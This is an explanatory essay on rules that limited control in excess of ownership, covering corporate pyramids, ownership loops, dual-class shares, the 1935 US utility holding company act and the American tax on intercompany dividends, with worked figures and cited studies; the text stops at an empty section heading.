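# Laws and index rules that limited control in excess of ownership

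## What is the gap between control and ownership, and how can a rule narrow it?

In the simplest kind of company, each share carries one vote and an equal claim on the profits, so a person who owns a tenth of the shares has a tenth of the votes. Several arrangements can separate votes from claims on profits, allowing a family, a founder or another company to control a firm while owning only a small part of it. *Corporate Ownership Around the World* (La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer, 1998) traced the owners behind the largest listed companies in 27 wealthy economies. Families or the state controlled most of these companies, typically with power well beyond their share of the capital.

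Since the 1930s, several governments have made rules to end or limit this gap. The United States acted in 1935 against pyramids of utility companies, Japan and Israel against pyramids across the whole economy, Korea against loops of shareholdings, and the EU against unequal voting rights in takeovers. In 2017, the firms that compile stock indexes began excluding some companies with unequal voting rights.

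Control rights are the power to decide what a company does, usually measured by the share of votes that someone holds or commands. Cash-flow rights are the share of a company's profits and value that belongs to a holder, whether directly or through other companies. For example, a founder who owns half of a company that owns half of another has cash-flow rights of a quarter in the second. The control–ownership wedge, or wedge, is the amount by which a holder's control rights exceed their cash-flow rights. The controller is the person, family or body that ultimately commands a company or business group. A business group is a set of legally separate companies under one controller.

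Lawmakers object to the wedge on two grounds. First, a controller who bears little of a company's losses can gain by moving value out of it, for instance by making it overpay for an asset he owns outright. Second, the wedge lets someone with a moderate fortune control a business empire, and Morck, Wolfenzon and Yeung argue that the owners of such empires may use their political influence to protect their position. Closing the wedge completely can solve the first problem without solving the second, because a controller who buys out all the outside shareholders still runs everything he ran before. *Regulatory Measures to Dismantle Pyramidal Business Groups* (Hamdani, Kosenko and Yafeh, 2020) describes the American measures of the 1930s as aimed at economic power, and Korea's reforms after its 1997 financial crisis as aimed mainly at the treatment of outside shareholders. According to the OECD,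 Israel's reforms addressed both.

### Pyramids, loops and ten-vote shares

A pyramid is a chain in which one company controls a second, which controls a third, with outside shareholders at each level. Suppose a family owns 51% of a holding company (a company whose main business is to own controlling stakes in others), which owns 51% of company B, which owns 51% of company C. The majority stake at each level lets the family choose the boards of all three companies. But its claim on C's profits shrinks at each step, to 0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51 = 13.3%. If C pays a dividend of $100 million and the companies above pass on all they receive, outside shareholders in C get $49 million, those in B about $25 million and those in the holding company about $13 million. The family gets the remaining $13.3 million. It controls 51% of C's votes, so the wedge between its votes and its ownership is 37.7 percentage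 points, though 51% of the votes is enough to decide ordinary matters.

A tier is one level of companies in a pyramid. This section counts the top company as a tier, so the example has three tiers, the same as the number of links. Bebchuk, Kraakman and Triantis (2000) point out in *Stock Pyramids, Cross-Ownership, and Dual Class Equity* that the product of the stakes has no lower limit, so a long enough chain gives full control with as small a share of the cash flow as the controller likes.

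In a circular shareholding, a closed chain of at least three stakes, affiliates own part of the company that controls them. Suppose a founder owns 10% of company A, A controls B, B controls C, and C owns 30% of A. Whoever runs A decides how C votes, so the founder commands 40% of A's votes, which is normally enough to control A if many small holders own the other 60%. His control of A therefore depends largely on votes he can direct only because he already controls A. He need not have paid for any of the 30% stake himself. His cash-flow rights are slightly more than 10% because A indirectly owns part of itself. If A owns half of B and B owns half of C, his cash-flow rights are 10.8%, and the wedge between them and his voting rights is about 29 percentage points.

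Bebchuk and his co-authors give a formula for the simplest structure similar to the loop, in which two companies hold shares in each other. If each owns a fraction *h* of the other and the controller directly owns a fraction *s* of both, his cash-flow rights are *s*/(1 − *h*), because the cash flow ultimately goes only to the owners of the shares that the two companies don't hold. With *s* at 10% and *h* at 40%, he has half the votes and 16.7% of the cash flow. Here too, his cash-flow rights can be arbitrarily small while he keeps half the votes. They fall to 5% if he directly owns 2.6% of each company and the companies own 47.4% of each other.

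Dual-class shares achieve the same thing within one company by giving two or more classes of shares different numbers of votes per share. If the founder holds 10 shares with ten votes each and the public holds 90 shares with one vote each, the founder has 100 of the 190 votes. That is 52.6% of the votes on 10% of the equity, a wedge of 42.6 percentage points.

Controllers can also combine the devices. La Porta and his co-authors report that in the mid-1990s the Canadian businessman Peter Munk had 79.7% of the votes in Horsham, a listed holding company, with 7.3% of its capital. Horsham owned 16.3% of the mining company Barrick Gold, which Munk chaired and ran. His share of Barrick's cash flow through that chain was therefore about 1.2% (7.3% of 16.3%).

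### Minimum ownership for control

The wedge between control and ownership describes a particular holder on a particular day. A natural measure for comparing rules is the minimum ownership for control, which is the smallest cash-flow stake with which a controller can keep control while obeying the rule. *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* (Bebchuk and Kastiel, 2018) calculates such a minimum company by company for American dual-class firms, and the same arithmetic works for laws.

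If a controller holds just over 50% at every link of a pyramid, the minimum share of the bottom company's cash flow needed for control is about one half multiplied by itself once for each link. Four links require 6.25% and two require 25%, so a rule that cuts pyramids from four links to two quadruples what the controller must own. For dual-class shares, where one class has *k* votes per share and the other has one, the minimum is 1/(*k* + 1). (Bebchuk and Kastiel give 18.2% for a ratio of five to one, but the formula gives 16.7%.) Some countries instead limit non-voting shares to a fraction of the capital. Where the limit is half, as Bebchuk and Kastiel report for Germany and Japan among others, a controller needs half of the voting shares, or 25% of the capital.

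| What the law permits | Smallest cash-flow stake that carries half the votes |
|---|---|
| One company, one vote per share | 50% |
| Two votes against one | 33.3% |
| Pyramid of two links | 25% |
| Non-voting shares up to half the capital | 25% |
| Five votes against one | 16.7% |
| Ten votes against one | 9.1% |
| Pyramid of four links | 6.25% |
| Pyramid of two links, with ten-vote shares at both | 0.8% |

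The last line is a problem for lawmakers because a country that limits pyramids to two links but still allows ten-vote shares permits a wider gap between control and ownership than a plain four-link pyramid produces. The minimum stake needed for control therefore depends on everything the law allows, and judging one rule in isolation can make it seem more effective than it is.

The gap also depends on what counts as control. La Porta and his co-authors treat 20% of the votes as usually enough, and *The Great Pyramids of America* (Kandel, Kosenko and colleagues, 2013) explains that this is because small shareholders seldom vote. If 20% suffices at every link, a controller needs only 0.16% of the cash flow with four links and 4% with two. The shorter pyramid requires a much larger stake, but 4% is still small. Comparisons between rules only make sense if they use the same threshold.

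Raising a very low minimum ownership stake by one percentage point should do more good than raising a moderate one by the same amount. Bebchuk and Kastiel imagine a decision that brings the controller a private benefit *B* and reduces the company's value by *L*. A controller who owns a fraction *a* of the company bears *a* × *L* of the loss, so he gains whenever *L* is smaller than *B*/*a*. If the private benefit is $100 million, a controller with 25% gains until the damage reaches $400 million, and one with 6.25% gains until it reaches $1.6 billion. A fall in the stake from 30% to 25% raises this threshold by about $67 million, while a fall from 10% to 5% raises it by $1 billion.

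The extent of this harm in real companies is less certain. Bebchuk and Kastiel cite considerable evidence of it, including a study of American dual-class firms from 1995 to 2002 in which Gompers, Ishii and Metrick found that company value rose with insiders' cash-flow rights and fell with their voting rights. But a study for the European Commission, summarised by European Sources Online in *McCreevy steps back from big push for ‘one-share, one-vote’* (2007), found no conclusive evidence that departures from proportional voting worsen performance, although investors viewed them negatively. In *One Share-One Vote* (2007), a survey of the empirical work, Adams and Ferreira warn of problems in interpreting the results. One difficulty is that controllers choose their own structures. If those who expect large private benefits are the most likely to set up a wedge, the wedge may not be the whole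 cause of their companies' low value. I think the incentive argument is sound, but the size of the effect is still an open question.

### Four kinds of lever

The most direct approach is to ban the structure or limit it. A rule can cap the number of tiers, ban ownership loops, cap the vote ratio, or require a minimum stake at each link. Each of these changes the minimum ownership needed for control by a calculable amount. Bebchuk and Kastiel recommend a clause that sets this minimum directly, by converting high-vote shares into ordinary ones when the controller's stake drops below a set level.

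A state can leave pyramids legal but make them expensive by taxing dividends each time they pass from one company to another. The tax compounds with every tier. At an illustrative rate of 10%, a dividend from the bottom of a three-tier pyramid is taxed twice on its way to the top, leaving 81% of it. With four tiers, 73% is left. The exemptions matter as much as the rate. The American tax of the 1930s exempted parents with very large stakes in their subsidiaries, so a group could avoid it by raising those stakes, which narrowed the gap between control and ownership.

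The EU's breakthrough rule suspends votes only during a takeover bid. At other times the controller votes as before. The prospect of losing control to a bidder is meant to discipline him in the meantime, which assumes that bidders will appear and that the rule applies to the company.

The remaining option is to make the company's shares less attractive to investors. Funds that copy an index generally buy what is in it, so a company left out of the index loses some buyers and may have to sell its shares for less. The founder can keep his extra votes if he accepts that discount. This approach sets no minimum stake, and its effect depends on the size of the discount.

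### How to tell whether a rule worked

Governments and researchers often report the number of loops, tiers or dual-class firms because these are easy to count, but such counts can overstate or understate the wedge between control and ownership. A taller pyramid can have a smaller wedge. Three links of 95% give the controller 95% of the bottom company's votes and 86% of its cash flow, a wedge of about 9 points, while two links of 50% give 50% of the votes and 25% of the cash flow, a wedge of 25 points. A wholly owned company in the middle of a chain adds a level without widening the wedge. If C in the earlier example sells its 30% of A to a foundation that the founder runs, the loop is gone but he still commands 40% of the votes. A threshold can also hide a wedge. Horsham's stake in Barrick Gold fell short of 20%, so La Porta and his co-authors had to classify Barrick as widely held on their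 main definition, although they thought Munk evidently controlled it.

Dual-class counts also lump together very different firms. Bebchuk and Kastiel examined 122 American companies with dual-class shares and a controller in 2017. In 9.8% of them the controller owned 10% of the equity or less, but the existing charters would have let 81.2% of the controllers go that low without losing control. A count of dual-class firms captures neither figure. Many controllers therefore own far more than they must, so a rule can raise the legal minimum considerably before it forces anyone to act.

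For each rule in the following sections, the first question is whether existing wedges shrank, measured in votes and cash flow where the data allow. Whether the rule prevented new wedges is a separate question, especially under grandfathering, which exempts structures that predate the rule. A grandfathering rule may leave every old wedge in place and still prevent wedges at new companies.

A rule can fail to narrow the gap if control moves to another device. Ratio caps, for example, do not restrict a charter that guarantees a family a fixed share of the votes. Ford's founding family has 40% of the votes under such a clause, and kept that share while its equity stake fell from 12% in 1956 to 1.78% in early 2015.

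It is harder to tell how much of the change a rule caused. American pyramids declined under several laws at once, and Hamdani and his co-authors attribute part of the change in Israel to the groups' own debts. A fair test compares companies that the rule covered with similar ones that it did not. Such comparisons are not always available, so some conclusions have to rest on timing and on what controllers did just above and below a legal threshold.

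The final question is whether the rule survived. A rule's effects can end before the rule does or long outlast it, because a controller who expects repeal can wait for it, and one who has already sold his stakes may not be able to rebuild them after repeal.

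## How did the 1935 Act break up the American utility pyramids?

Around 1930, a small number of holding companies controlled most of the American electricity industry. Sixteen systems, meaning holding companies together with the companies under them, produced 76.4% of the electricity from privately owned plants between 1929 and 1932, and three systems produced 44.5%. These figures come from *The Regulation of Public-Utility Holding Companies* (1995), a staff report by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates securities markets.

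Pérez-González (2015), in *Organizational Form and Firm Performance*, notes that 41 of the 57 holding companies operating in 1935 were chartered between 1922 and 1932. During the 1920s, the number of generating companies fell from about 4,300 to 1,600 as larger firms absorbed small local ones. The groups could provide a town's power company with engineers and capital that it would have struggled to find alone. They also had a way around price regulation. State regulators let a utility recover its costs from customers, so a parent in another state could sell services to its own subsidiary at a high price and leave the customers to pay. The Federal Trade Commission investigated the industry for seven years, filling 101 volumes, and found that some parents made profits of 50% to over 300% of the cost of such services.

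### Control through a sliver of common stock

According to the SEC staff, promoters usually bought voting control of a top holding company that had raised most of its money from bonds and non-voting preferred stock, which carries a fixed dividend. The top company bought a majority of the votes in several lower holding companies financed in a similar way, and these held the votes in the operating utilities. In five systems in 1931, the holders of common stock worth less than 1% of the system's assets controlled all of it.

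This seems to conflict with data from Kandel and colleagues, who reconstructed American business groups in all industries from 1926 to 1950. They found that controllers held an average of 72% of the common shares of the listed companies directly below them, and that extreme gaps between control and ownership of common shares were rare.

An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose an operating company has $1 billion of assets and raised a quarter of that from common stock. A lower holding company owns 70% of the common stock, worth $175 million, and raised a quarter of its own money, about $44 million, from common stock. A top company, also a quarter funded by common stock, owns 70% of the lower company's common stock, and the controller owns 70% of the top company's. His stake is worth $5.4 million, or 0.54% of the operating company's assets, but he indirectly owns 34.3% of its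 common equity (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

The SEC's figure compares a controller's investment with all the assets, including those that lenders paid for, so it partly measures debt. Debt magnifies a shareholder's gains and losses without taking votes away from other shareholders. Non-voting preferred stock, by contrast, widens the wedge between control and ownership, because its holders supply equity but get no vote. If each company in the example had issued as much preferred stock as common, the controller would have supplied only 4.3% of the equity, counted through the chain of companies. Kandel and his co-authors left out shares with no votes or only conditional votes, and they warn that this may understate the wedge. I expect the understatement to be large for the utilities.

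The same financing made the systems fragile. The holding companies owed bondholders interest whether or not the utilities earned anything, and those at the top depended on dividends from the companies below them to pay it. Between 1929 and 1936, 53 holding companies went bankrupt, and 23 more defaulted on interest and asked their creditors for easier terms. The best-known failure was Samuel Insull's empire, which collapsed in late 1931 and early 1932. According to *From Insull to Enron* (Cudahy and Henderson, 2005), the collapse wiped out the holdings of 600,000 shareholders and 500,000 bondholders.

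### What the Act required

President Roosevelt wanted to abolish most utility holding companies. The Senate passed a bill to break up the systems, and the House passed one that would have regulated them but left them nearly intact. The industry called the break-up provision the "death sentence". Pérez-González credits its survival to a scandal over the holding companies' lobbying, whose cost they could recover from customers. Roosevelt signed a compromise on August 26, 1935.

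The *Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935* lists control "through disproportionately small investment" among the evils Congress meant to remedy. A company counted as a holding company if it owned or could vote at least 10% of the voting securities of an electric or gas utility, or of another holding company. The test used votes, so a promoter could not escape it by putting up little capital. A company that met this threshold could apply to the SEC for release from holding company status by showing that it had no controlling influence. The SEC could also treat a holder below 10% as a holding company if it found such an influence after a hearing.

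The 10% test applied to companies, partnerships, trusts and organised groups. An individual came under the Act only if the SEC made a finding against him. The Act also set no minimum stake for the person at the top of a system. It narrowed the gap between control and ownership by removing companies between that person and the utilities.

Every holding company had to register with the SEC or qualify for an exemption. A company that did neither could not sell power across state lines, or use the mail to offer securities to the public or make service contracts with utilities. Registration gave the SEC control over a company's finances and structure.

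The Act's exemptions were broad. The SEC had to exempt three kinds of holding company unless it found that the exemption would harm the public, investors or consumers: those that operated mainly within one state, those that were mainly operating utilities in their home state and the states next to it, and those whose main business was not utilities. Congress was trying to reach the systems that state regulators could not, so a pyramid inside a single state could escape the federal limits.

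Section 11 contained the death sentence. Under section 11(b)(1), the SEC had to confine each registered holding company to one "integrated" system, plus businesses reasonably connected with it. For electricity, this meant plants and lines in a single area that the owner had connected, or could connect, and could run economically as one. A holding company could keep a second system only if three conditions held:

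- The second system would lose substantial economies if it became independent.
- The additional systems were all in one state, in adjoining states or in a neighbouring foreign country.
- The combination was not so large that it harmed local management, efficiency or regulation.

This rule limited geography and size. It could force a parent to give up a distant utility even if the parent owned every share and so had no control in excess of its ownership.

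Section 11(b)(2) dealt more directly with the gap between control and ownership. It required the SEC to remove companies that needlessly complicated a system and to correct any unfair distribution of votes among its security holders. At the end of 1938, the public held about $2 billion of preferred stock in registered holding companies, and more than half of it was behind on its dividends. Many of the unpaid holders had supplied much of the capital but had little say in how the companies were run.

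Other sections of the Act stopped new wedges from forming between ownership and control. Any stock a registered company issued generally had to be common stock with at least as many votes per share as any it already had, with exceptions for refinancing and for operating utilities. The company could not borrow from its utilities, and companies in its system had to provide services to one another at cost. Both rules made it harder for a controller to take money out of a subsidiary, whatever his stake. The Act also banned registered holding companies and their subsidiaries from making political contributions, which addressed the worry about political power.

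### How many layers were legal?

Authors disagree about how many tiers of companies the Act allowed. Kandel and colleagues describe the limit as two tiers, a listed holding company above listed operating companies. Pérez-González describes it as two corporate layers above the operating company, which allows one more company in the chain.

The text of section 11(b)(2) supports Pérez-González. A holding company had to stop being the holding company of any subsidiary that itself had a holding company as a subsidiary. Suppose A controls B, B controls C, and C controls an operating utility. C is a holding company, so A has to give up B, or the group has to remove a level. If C is only an operating utility, the chain is legal. The Act therefore allowed three tiers, counting the top company and the operating company.

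Whether a utility group could have two tiers or three affects the minimum ownership needed for control. If a controller needs half the common stock at each link, including his own link to the top company, he can control the utility with 12.5% of its common equity through three tiers, or 25% through two. Three tiers was the maximum, and the SEC could remove a second holding company that it considered unnecessary. That may be why Kandel and his co-authors describe the rule as they do.

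### From registration to break-up

The industry at first refused to register with the SEC. The SEC sued Electric Bond and Share, one of the largest systems, and in 1938 the Supreme Court upheld the registration rules. Most of the holding companies registered that year. In 1940 the SEC began formal break-up proceedings against the largest systems. Kandel and his co-authors incorrectly date the Court's decision to that year.

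In between, the SEC had tried to persuade companies to propose their own plans for complying, as Section 11(e) allowed. The SEC held a hearing on each plan and could approve it if it was necessary to meet the Act's requirements and fair to everyone it affected. The company could then ask the SEC to take the plan to a federal court, which judged its fairness for itself and could take possession of the company's assets to carry it out. In most of the first proposals, the groups tried to keep what they already had. They had little reason to offer more while they still hoped the courts would strike the provision down.

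Companies had one year to comply with a formal order, and the SEC could extend this by a year, but litigation took much longer. The SEC ordered the North American Company, another large system, to keep only one integrated system, and North American fought the order up to the Supreme Court. The Court upheld section 11(b)(1) in 1946. Later that year it upheld section 11(b)(2) in a case brought by two holding companies in the middle of the Electric Bond and Share system.

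In about 1935, Electric Bond and Share had more than 150 subsidiaries in 16 states, with at least seven corporate layers. Its utilities were too far apart to connect into one network, so it could not meet the Act's geographic test just by simplifying its corporate structure. In 1942, the SEC ordered two intermediate companies, American Power & Light and Electric Power & Light, to dissolve. They broke up after losing in the Supreme Court. In 1949, Electric Power & Light's utilities in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and New Orleans went to a new regional holding company, Middle South Utilities, now called Entergy. Those utilities still had a parent, but it ran a connected system in one region and did not have Electric Bond and Share's chain of companies above it.

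This was close to the usual result. Pérez-González reports that the main holding company typically ceased to exist, and its largest integrated system continued as one company, often with its own holding company. The parent distributed shares in the distant utilities to its investors as dividends, or sold the utilities to new owners.

Distributing the utility shares to the holding company's own shareholders was an effective way to close the wedge between votes and cash flow, because nobody had to find a buyer. Suppose a controller owns 30% of a holding company that owns 60% of a utility. He controls 60% of the utility's votes but has only 18% of its cash flow. If the holding company distributes its utility shares in proportion to ownership, he ends up with 18% of both. He might still have great influence as the largest shareholder, but he no longer controls the votes on shares that other investors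 paid for.

### How far the pyramids shrank

By the end of 1950, holding companies had made 759 divestitures under the Act, with assets of more than $10 billion, according to an SEC chairman whom Kandel and colleagues cite. An earlier count, for June 1945, was about 345. If the two counts are comparable, more than half of the divestitures came after June 1945, when most of the delay was over.

The groups also covered less territory. Ten registered groups operated in ten or more states in December 1938, but none did by 1950. The average number of pyramid levels in the surviving utility groups fell from four in 1940 to two in 1950.

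Suppose a controller owns 70% at each link, close to the average stake that Kandel and his co-authors found. With four tiers, he has 70% of the votes in the bottom company and 24% of its common equity. With two tiers, he has the same votes and 49% of the equity, so the wedge falls from 46 percentage points to 21. This is only an illustration, since nobody seems to have measured votes and cash-flow rights across the whole industry before and after the Act, and the average for surviving groups leaves out the ones that disappeared.

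Pérez-González's ownership data also cover those cases. He traced the chain of owners in 1935 above each of 291 operating companies, which together held 94% of the industry's assets. He could also trace the 1955 chain for 213 of them.

| Companies above the operating utility | Share of utilities, 1935 | Share of utilities, 1955 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 59% |
| One | 21% | 38.5% |
| Two | 28% | 2.3% |
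| More than two | 36% | 0% |

Ninety-three of the 213 had left a group and become standalone companies. By 1955, no utility in the sample had more than two companies above it, the limit under the Act, and very few had two. The part of the wedge that came from chains of companies had gone, although a standalone company can still have a dominant shareholder or unequal votes.

Geography gives good reason to think the Act caused much of this. If utilities had left their groups only because of the Depression or changes in the capital markets, their distance from head office should not have mattered much. Pérez-González measured the share of each group's utilities that were at least 500 miles from the ultimate parent. Utilities in the third of groups with the highest share were 2.9 times as likely to become standalone as those in the third with the lowest. Being more than 100 miles away made no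 clear difference, as one would expect if a parent could still connect utilities at that distance.

The Act did not reach every utility group, and it was not the only law that discouraged pyramids. New taxes on dividends between companies made tall pyramids expensive. Still, 104 listed companies across all industries left business groups between 1937 and 1950, and 34 of them were on the SEC's list of companies restructuring under the Act.

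### Did investors and customers gain?

If controllers were taking money from the outside shareholders of their subsidiaries, those shareholders should have welcomed a law that broke up the groups. Mahoney (2012), in *The Public Utility Pyramids*, tested this by looking at how utility share prices moved when news from Congress made the Act more or less likely to pass.

As expected, the top holding companies lost value on news that favoured the Act, but so did their subsidiaries. Both gained on news that went against it. Mahoney concludes that outside shareholders benefited from having a controlling shareholder. This counts against the view that controllers were mainly robbing them. It is weaker evidence about the pyramids' effect on everyone else, because a share price reflects only what investors expect to receive.

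Pérez-González studied the effects on the utilities themselves. A simple comparison of standalone and group companies would be misleading, because parents might have kept their best utilities and sold the rest. He therefore used the 1935 distances to predict which companies the law would push out of their groups, and used only that predicted part of the change to estimate the effect of independence. His main comparison covers 179 companies in 1937–39 and 1955–60.

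Independence raised operating profit as a share of assets by 3 to 4.2 percentage points, a large gain compared with the average of about 9%. The share of electricity lost before it reached customers fell by 2.2 points, from an average of about 11%. Standalone companies also produced an estimated 25% to 35% more, though the margin of error is wide and the true gain could be below 10%. Prices did not change systematically across the whole sample, but they fell at companies whose former holding companies had fought the Act on the ground that it would cause them severe losses.

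Even so, belonging to a group seems to have helped small utilities when the group had few layers. In the late 1930s, before the break-up, group companies produced about 25% more from the same inputs than standalone companies and charged 23% less. Companies with four or more layers above them had lost most of this advantage.

The estimates of the later gains have two limitations. The method assumes that distance from the parent affected performance only by making independence more likely, but many parents were based in the Northeast or Chicago, so distant utilities were often in the South and West, which grew quickly after the war. When Pérez-González controls for company and state characteristics, his main findings hold, but the estimated gain in output shrinks. He also cannot separate the effect of a smaller wedge from that of local management, because a utility that left a distant parent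 got both at once. He himself suggests that managers did better when they had only one company to run.

I think both studies can be right because they answer different questions. Mahoney measures how the prospect of the whole Act changed the value of utility shares in 1935. Pérez-González measures how companies that left their groups did compared with companies that stayed. A law could lower the value of the whole industry and still leave the companies it separated better off than those it didn't.

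Timing may explain some of the difference too. Investors in 1935 faced years of litigation and perhaps forced sales in a depressed market, while the gains Pérez-González found appear in the late 1950s. At a discount rate of 8%, a dollar of profit twenty years away is worth about 21 cents today. Another possible explanation is that the groups had been overcharging customers. A subsidiary's outside shareholders could have shared in the proceeds, and would then have lost from a reform that helped customers. The price cuts at companies leaving the most combative groups fit this explanation, but the lack of a general fall in prices suggests that it explains only part of the difference.

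So the evidence that the Act removed layers is much stronger than the evidence about who gained from their removal.

### Repeal in 2005

The SEC had largely finished the break-up by 1952, but the Act stayed in force for another half-century. In the early 1980s, the SEC told Congress that the Act had achieved its purposes and recommended repeal. Its staff recommended repeal again in 1995, provided that regulators could still inspect the groups' books and audit dealings between their companies. The staff argued that other securities laws now protected investors, and that the burdens of the limits on finance and expansion outweighed their benefits.

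By then, most of the industry was outside the Act's main restrictions. There were 15 registered holding companies and several hundred exempt ones. In 1993, the exempt companies held 57.6% of the assets of investor-owned electric utilities, and the registered ones held 18.9%.

*Time to Repeal the Public Utility Holding Company Act*, an article in the Cato Journal, argued that the Act restricted takeovers and shielded entrenched managers. This is plausible, since a company that bought 10% of a utility risked becoming a holding company subject to the Act's restrictions. By deterring such purchases, a law meant to limit control by holders of small stakes could protect managers who owned almost no shares.

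Congress repealed the Act in 2005, ending its limits on layers and geography and its ban on political contributions, and replaced it with a much narrower law on access to books and records. Kandel and his co-authors mistakenly wrote in 2013 that the Act "remains in force".

There is little sign that the old pyramids came back, though the evidence is thin. As of 2002, before the Act was repealed, pyramids controlled only 0.91% of American public companies, the second-lowest share among 45 countries, according to data cited in *The Corporate Pyramid Fable* (Bank and Cheffins, 2010). In 2013, Kandel and his co-authors still described nearly all large listed American companies as freestanding, but they relied partly on the same older data.

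Large utility groups could return without a gap between control and ownership if the parents bought all the common stock of their utilities. A controller would have to leave some stock with outside shareholders at several levels to rebuild a pyramid like those of the 1920s, and the tax on dividends between companies still gives parents a reason to avoid small stakes.

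## What ended the American pyramids outside the utilities?

The 1935 Act applied only to electric and gas utilities, but by the middle of the century pyramids had almost vanished from the rest of the American economy too. The economist Morck attributed this mostly to a tax on dividends between companies. From 1918 to 1935, a company paid no tax on dividends it received from another company. Congress then began to tax them, and Morck called the tax part of a "highly successful strategy" to make pyramids uneconomic.

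Bank and Cheffins (2010), in *The Corporate Pyramid Fable*, replied that few pyramids had existed outside the utilities, and that the tax was too small to break them up. Kandel and colleagues, including Morck, then examined the investment manuals of the period. They found large business groups in many industries, and most of these groups lasted into the 1940s.

### How common were the pyramids?

Bank and Cheffins rely mainly on two studies from 1932. In the first, Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means classified the 200 largest non-financial companies by who controlled them. Bank and Cheffins count pyramidal features in 10 of the 106 industrial companies on that list, 7 of the 42 railways and 14 of the 52 utilities. In the second, James Bonbright and Means found 21 pure holding companies among the 97 largest industrial companies. Only two of these made a practice of owning less of a subsidiary than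 they could have acquired.

Kandel and his co-authors started from the same 200 companies but traced the chain of ownership up and down from each one. Their dataset covers 2,743 firms in six separate years between 1926 and 1950. They count a set of companies as a business group if at least three of them are listed and have the same ultimate controller. There were 26 such groups in 1932. Group companies held 81% of the assets in transport and utilities, 51% in chemicals and 37% in metals, but only 1% in trade and almost nothing in textiles or construction.

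Much of the disagreement comes from what each side counts. Berle and Means asked who controlled a given company, and they did not count a company with no dominant shareholder as part of a pyramid. The Pennsylvania Railroad had no dominant shareholder, but Kandel and his co-authors place it at the top of a group with dozens of listed railways. Half of their groups in 1932 had a top company with no dominant shareholder. The managers of these groups controlled a great deal of other people's capital, but no family was using a small fortune to control the groups.

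The asset shares also include wholly owned subsidiaries, where control does not exceed ownership. One big group can hold much of an industry's assets while adding only a few entries to a list of large companies.

Kandel and his co-authors generally treat a subsidiary as having outside shareholders if its parent owns less than 95%. A parent with 90% of three listed subsidiaries therefore counts as a group under the three-company threshold, though the wedge at each is small. A chain of two listed companies does not count, however little the controller owns. The authors found similar trends when they required at least four listed companies, but they do not report a test with two.

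In Bank and Cheffins's own data, stakes between companies appear fairly common. At the end of 1935, 331 of the 1,736 companies registered with the SEC had another company holding at least 10% of their common stock. Fewer than a third of these were majority stakes, but a smaller stake can be enough for control.

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. In an early draft of the same study, *Business Groups in the United States* (2013), Kandel, Kosenko and colleagues described the groups as "mostly in public utilities", counting transport as a utility. Outside utilities and railways, pyramids seem to have been important in a few heavy industries and rare in most others.

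### The fall between 1940 and 1950

Kandel and his co-authors first released their study in 2013 and published a revised version in 2019. The figures below come from the 2019 version, as Hamdani and colleagues reproduce them.

| Year | Business groups | Share of non-financial corporate assets | Share of all corporate assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1926 | 21 | 27.5% | 17.3% |
| 1929 | 29 | 40.2% | 23.5% |
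| 1932 | 26 | 55.2% | 34.5% |
| 1937 | 25 | 46.2% | 25.9% |
| 1940 | 28 | 45.4% | 22.2% |
| 1950 | 17 | 9.3% | 4.2% |

The 2013 paper lists 18 groups in 1950. According to its text, the groups' share of all corporate assets fell from over 40% to about 10%, but in the published version those figures match their share of non-financial corporate assets. The number of companies in groups fell from 1,012 to 321 over the decade (976 to 332 in the 2013 paper).

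Most of the decline therefore happened in the 1940s, later than Morck had originally thought. The dataset has no observations between 1940 and 1950. A new law on investment companies, changes to the dividend tax, the Supreme Court's decisions on the utility Act and the Second World War all fall within that gap.

The fall in assets may also overstate how much control the old controllers lost. A group with three listed companies drops out of the data, along with all its assets, as soon as one of them leaves. The controller may still run the other two, and even the third if he bought out its outside shareholders or merged it into its parent. Tax changes in the 1930s encouraged such mergers by favouring parents that absorbed partly owned subsidiaries.

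### The tax on dividends between companies

Roosevelt presented the tax as a safeguard against large companies splitting into small ones to avoid the higher rates Congress was introducing for companies with higher profits. Bank (2013), in *When We Taxed the Pyramids*, argues that the main target was the holding company. Robert Jackson, the government lawyer who made the case for the tax, wrote in a memorandum that it would discourage "the multiplication of intermediate holding companies".

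A year earlier, Congress had stopped most groups, but not railways, from filing consolidated tax returns, in which a group pays tax as if it were a single company. Dividends within the group cancel out in such a return, so many of the groups the new tax targeted could otherwise have avoided it.

In 1935 Congress made 10% of each dividend taxable, and in 1936 it raised this to 15%. With a corporate tax rate of 15%, a parent company then owed 15% of 15%, or 2.25% of the dividend. The same money was taxed again each time it moved up to another company. If the tax takes a fraction *t* of each payment and there are *n* payments, the top company receives (1 − *t*)<sup>*n*</sup> of the original dividend, where *n* is one less than the number of tiers, including the top company. The table shows what is left of a $100 dividend.

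| Tax on each payment | One payment | Two payments | Four payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25% (1936) | $97.75 | $95.55 | $91.30 |
| 6.9% (just before the 1986 tax reform) | $93.10 | $86.68 | $75.13 |
| 14% (early 1940s, according to Kandel and colleagues) | $86.00 | $73.96 | $54.70 |

Even a chain with four payments loses less than a tenth of the dividend when each payment is taxed at 2.25%. At 14% it loses almost half, which would be a strong reason to remove tiers.

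The 14% figure is hard to reconcile with Bank's history of the tax. When only 15% of a dividend was taxable, a 14% charge would have required a corporate tax rate of about 93%. Even the 52% rate of the early 1960s produced a charge of only 7.8%. The true figure for the 1940s was probably much closer to the middle row of the table than to the bottom one.

### The exemption for large stakes

From 1942, a parent fully escaped the tax only if it owned at least 95% of the subsidiary and filed a consolidated return, which Congress allowed again that year. Congress lowered the threshold to 80% in 1954, and in 1964 it made the full exemption available without a consolidated return. Kandel and his co-authors give the 1942 threshold as 85%, but they seem to have confused it with the part of a dividend that, according to Bank, any corporate shareholder could receive tax-free.

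At any of these thresholds, the exemption gives controllers a reason to keep a smaller wedge between control and ownership. Suppose a controller owns half of a top company, which controls a second company, which controls a third. If a half stake is enough for control at every link, he needs only 12.5% of the third company's cash flow. For its dividends to reach the top company untaxed, the stakes at the two lower links must meet the threshold. He then needs about 36% of the cash flow with a threshold of 85%, or about 45% with a threshold of 95%.

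The incentive to reach the 95% threshold is much stronger for parents already near it. Take a subsidiary worth $200 million that pays $10 million a year in dividends, and suppose the tax is 7%. A parent with 90% pays $630,000 a year in tax, which it can avoid by buying another 5% of the shares for $10 million, a return of 6.3% a year. A parent with 60% pays $420,000 a year and would have to spend $70 million to reach 95%, a return of only 0.6%. Until 1964, either parent would also have owed a 2% penalty tax on the group's income if it filed a consolidated return. The parent with 60% would do better to pay the tax on dividends, remove a tier or sell.

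### Did the tax work?

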